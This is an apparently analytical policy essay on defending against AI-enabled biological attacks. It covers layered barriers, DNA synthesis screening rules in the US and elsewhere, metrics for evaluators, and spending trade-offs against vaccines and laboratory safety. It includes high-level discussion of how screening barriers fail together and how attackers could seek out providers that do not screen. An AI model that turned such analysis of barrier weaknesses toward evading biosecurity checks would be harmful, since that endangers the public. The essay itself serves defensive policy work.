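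Deterrence instead aims to change what an attacker wants to do. Early warning and a fast vaccine reduce what a state could gain from an attack, while attribution (establishing who was responsible) increases what it could lose. In a workshop summary, CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats detection and attribution as central because it expects states to use biological weapons covertly. It says the necessary technologies mostly exist but do not yet work together as a system.

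### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker faces four independent barriers, each of which stops half of the attempts that reach it. Half of all attempts get past the first barrier, 25% past the second, 12.5% past the third and 6.25% past the fourth, so the four barriers together stop almost 94% of attempts.

Now suppose that two of the four barriers, a check on users of a biological AI tool and a check on customers of a DNA manufacturer, rely on the same proof of identity. A forged document that passes one check always passes the other, so the two work as a single barrier and 12.5% of attempts succeed. That is double the previous number, although there are still nominally four barriers. The shared credential for vetted researchers could create this problem if DNA manufacturers accepted it in place of their own checks.

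Barriers can also fail together because the same attackers are good at getting past all of them. If half of attempts came from novices, whom each barrier stops 90% of the time, and half from experts, whom each barrier stops 10% of the time, each barrier alone would stop half of all attempts. But about 66% of the experts would get past all four barriers, along with 0.01% of the novices, so about 33% of attempts would succeed, rather than the 6.25% expected if the barriers failed independently. Testing each barrier separately on an average user would not reveal this.

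Attackers may also try again. With a 6.25% chance of success each time, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders have less room for error. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of a RAND paper, warns that a single pathogen that gets past them could cause a global catastrophe.

Detection helps because it can limit the number of attempts. If each failed attempt had a 30% chance of leading to the attacker's arrest, the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 48% to about 18%. A DNA manufacturer that refuses a suspicious order is therefore much more useful if it also reports the order.

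Nobody knows the real percentages because a company cannot count the dangerous requests its safeguards missed, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Testers can attack a safeguard on purpose, but they may be more or less skilled than real attackers, and a result from March may not apply to a model released in June. The arithmetic is still useful for finding barriers that share a weakness, but it cannot give a trustworthy estimate of overall risk.

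### Synthesis screening

Synthesis screening is the barrier between a digital design and a physical agent, because most laboratories buy DNA and RNA from specialised manufacturers. It works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a biological AI tool or a textbook.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes screening from a manufacturer's point of view. The company compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the molecule. Companies that skip these checks have lower costs and may win the order, so Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. His argument could still be right even though his company would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its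 competitors.

Checking orders against a list works best when the danger resembles something already known. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists will not be enough once new organisms become easy to design, although it considers designing them well beyond current AI. Microsoft's study of redesigned proteins showed that developers have to keep testing and updating the screening software.

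Manufacturers could also ask how a customer designed a sequence. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that biological AI tools keep records that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. The researchers say the technology is ready, but that no organisation exists to run a shared system and few institutions have enough staff to review the records.

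The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 to replace the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, and report flagged orders. Scientists who break the rules could lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

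The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress could fill this gap. One of them, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI wrote that it hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress.

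NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding, according to Drew Endy of Stanford University, who is quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and national governments. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have had a binding screening law in force at the end of 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign manufacturers that want American customers would have to comply. This would not work on manufacturers that sell mainly elsewhere. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's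 *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the philanthropy Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and they want attackers to be unable to tell which providers might let an order through.

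If 80% of providers screened, an attacker who chose one at random would face screening four times out of five, but an attacker who knew which providers did not screen could avoid it. An evaluator should therefore publish overall results and give the names of failing companies only to regulators.

### What an evaluator could measure

Evaluators cannot directly measure the risk of a rare attack, but they can measure whether each part of the framework works and how much it burdens legitimate users. RAND and Helena held a second workshop in May 2026, where 15 experts worked on implementing the measures proposed in January. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that the experts' task included identifying metrics for success. The table lists six suggested metrics for a joint framework.

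| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Record the time from application to final decision, including appeals | A host could improve the average by quickly refusing difficult cases |
| Wrongful refusals | Have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of refusals | Scientists who were too discouraged to apply do not appear |
| Audit findings | Count serious faults and the share that the host fixes on time | A better auditor may find more faults in a safer system |
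| Leaks | Count known escapes of restricted data or model weights, and how long each went unnoticed | A host that never looks for leaks will report none |
| Response time | Run exercises without warning and time each step | Staff may respond faster if they know an exercise is coming |
| High-risk tools covered | Divide the number of high-risk tools with working access controls by the number of all known high-risk tools | Developers can improve the figure by rating their tools as low-risk |

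The Global Risk Index gives a starting point for the last measure. About eight of its 13 Red tools were fully open-source when assessed, so at most five (38%) could have had effective access controls. An evaluator should count academic tools as carefully as commercial ones. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra says that pharmaceutical companies already restrict many of their tools and data, and that open ones are more concerning.

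The measures need to be read together. A host could cut waiting times to zero by approving everyone, so the evaluator should also submit invented applications, some of which the host ought to refuse. The test also needs enough of these bad applications. If a host correctly refused all 20 in a test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If it correctly refused all 100 in a larger test, that figure would fall to about 3%.

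Exercises can show whether the parties work together. For example, an evaluator could invent a customer who asks two chatbots slightly odd questions, applies for a restricted tool and places harmless test orders with several DNA manufacturers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, such signals may be ambiguous separately but form a recognisable pattern when combined. The evaluator would record whether anybody connected the signals, how long it took and who had the authority to act. A few senior people at each organisation would know about the exercise so that they could stop colleagues from reporting it to the police.

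Suppose the first exercise took nine days: one for a company to review the conversations, six for its lawyers to approve a warning, and two for the government to find the right official. Faster classifiers would hardly help, but a legal agreement signed in advance might save most of the six days.

Other weapons need different measures. For radiological weapons, an evaluator could look at how many radioactive sources go missing and how quickly regulators recover them. For chemical weapons, an exercise could test whether suppliers report a suspicious order for precursors. For nuclear weapons, unexplained losses of enriched uranium or plutonium matter far more than how quickly an AI company closes an account.

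### Why an absence of attacks proves little

Biological attacks were already very rare, so the absence of an attack does not show that a framework works. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

Suppose serious attacks would occur on average once every 25 years without a framework, and that a good framework would halve the rate. The chance of five years without a serious attack would be 82% without the framework and 90% with it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the framework worked would raise that only to about 52% after five such years. It would take about 55 years without an attack for that record to be three times as likely under a framework that worked as under one that had no effect,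 and by then the AI models, and probably the framework, would be unrecognisable.

The underlying rate of attacks may also change. If AI doubled the danger while the framework halved it, the number of attacks would stay the same and the framework would seem to have done nothing. Nor would an attack prove the framework useless, because the framework might have prevented others. The evaluator would learn much more from investigating how the attacker got past each barrier than from knowing only that an attack had occurred.

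Near misses are more common than attacks and therefore more informative. If manufacturers reported 40 suspicious orders in a year and investigators found that three customers had lied about their work, the evaluator could learn which check had exposed them. A rise in reports could mean more danger or better reporting, so the evaluator would need to know whether the reporting rules had changed.

### Is the money better spent on countermeasures?

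Some biologists would rather spend more on vaccines, treatments and hospitals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers synthesis screening necessary but only one of many tools, according to 王. She wants more resources for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* gives a more technical version of the argument. Its author, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, says that current AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. The best defence against AI-enabled attacks is therefore the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, plus a few measures specific to AI.

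According to an earlier article in War on the Rocks (2026), attackers can now design threats to evade disease surveillance and defeat stockpiled medicines. This warning goes beyond the published evidence on AI-designed viruses but is a good reason to invest in vaccine factories that can switch quickly to a new target, as well as stocks of particular drugs.

Countermeasures also take time. If cases doubled every five days and nothing slowed the spread, ten infections would become about ten million in the 100 days that CEPI allows for a vaccine. The Belfer Center describes China's increasing dominance in parts of the pharmaceutical supply chain, so factories may also lack ingredients. After a nuclear detonation, medical countermeasures could treat some survivors but could not prevent most of the damage.

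The comparison is partly misleading because RAND counts rapid outbreak response among its nine measures. Preparing for an attack can also help deter one, which is the idea behind the title of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The practical question is how to divide additional funding.

Very large potential losses make it hard to check whether the framework lowers the risk. If better synthesis screening cost $100 million a year and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, screening would pay for itself by reducing the annual probability of a pandemic by one in 100,000. No evaluator could detect such a small change, and the same calculation would justify almost any other $100 million programme that plausibly helped.

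Countermeasures probably deserve most of the public money, because they also protect people from natural pandemics and from attackers whom access rules cannot stop. Synthesis screening still seems worth funding because it is relatively cheap and can stop an attack before anyone falls ill. Expensive access controls are harder to justify, particularly for AI tools whose equivalents are already public.

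### Is it better spent on laboratory safety?

Laboratory accidents have a longer record than AI-enabled attacks. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories, and the Beijing infections spread to other people.

Better laboratory security can also prevent deliberate attacks. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, though some experts doubt the evidence. If the FBI was right, no restriction on AI would have stopped him, because he already had the knowledge and the anthrax. Background checks, inventories and colleagues who felt able to report their concerns would have been more likely to stop him.

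But these measures work only in laboratories that follow them. They would not stop someone working in a rented room, and a secret government weapons programme might follow excellent safety rules and still make weapons. Laboratory safety therefore complements synthesis screening, which can catch people with no connection to a regulated laboratory.

Screening DNA purchases competes with other biosafety work for staff. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the new American screening policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, 王 reports. Unless universities hire more officers, those checking DNA purchases will have less time to inspect freezers and train students. Federal agencies could prevent this by funding extra biosafety staff through the grants that impose the screening requirement.
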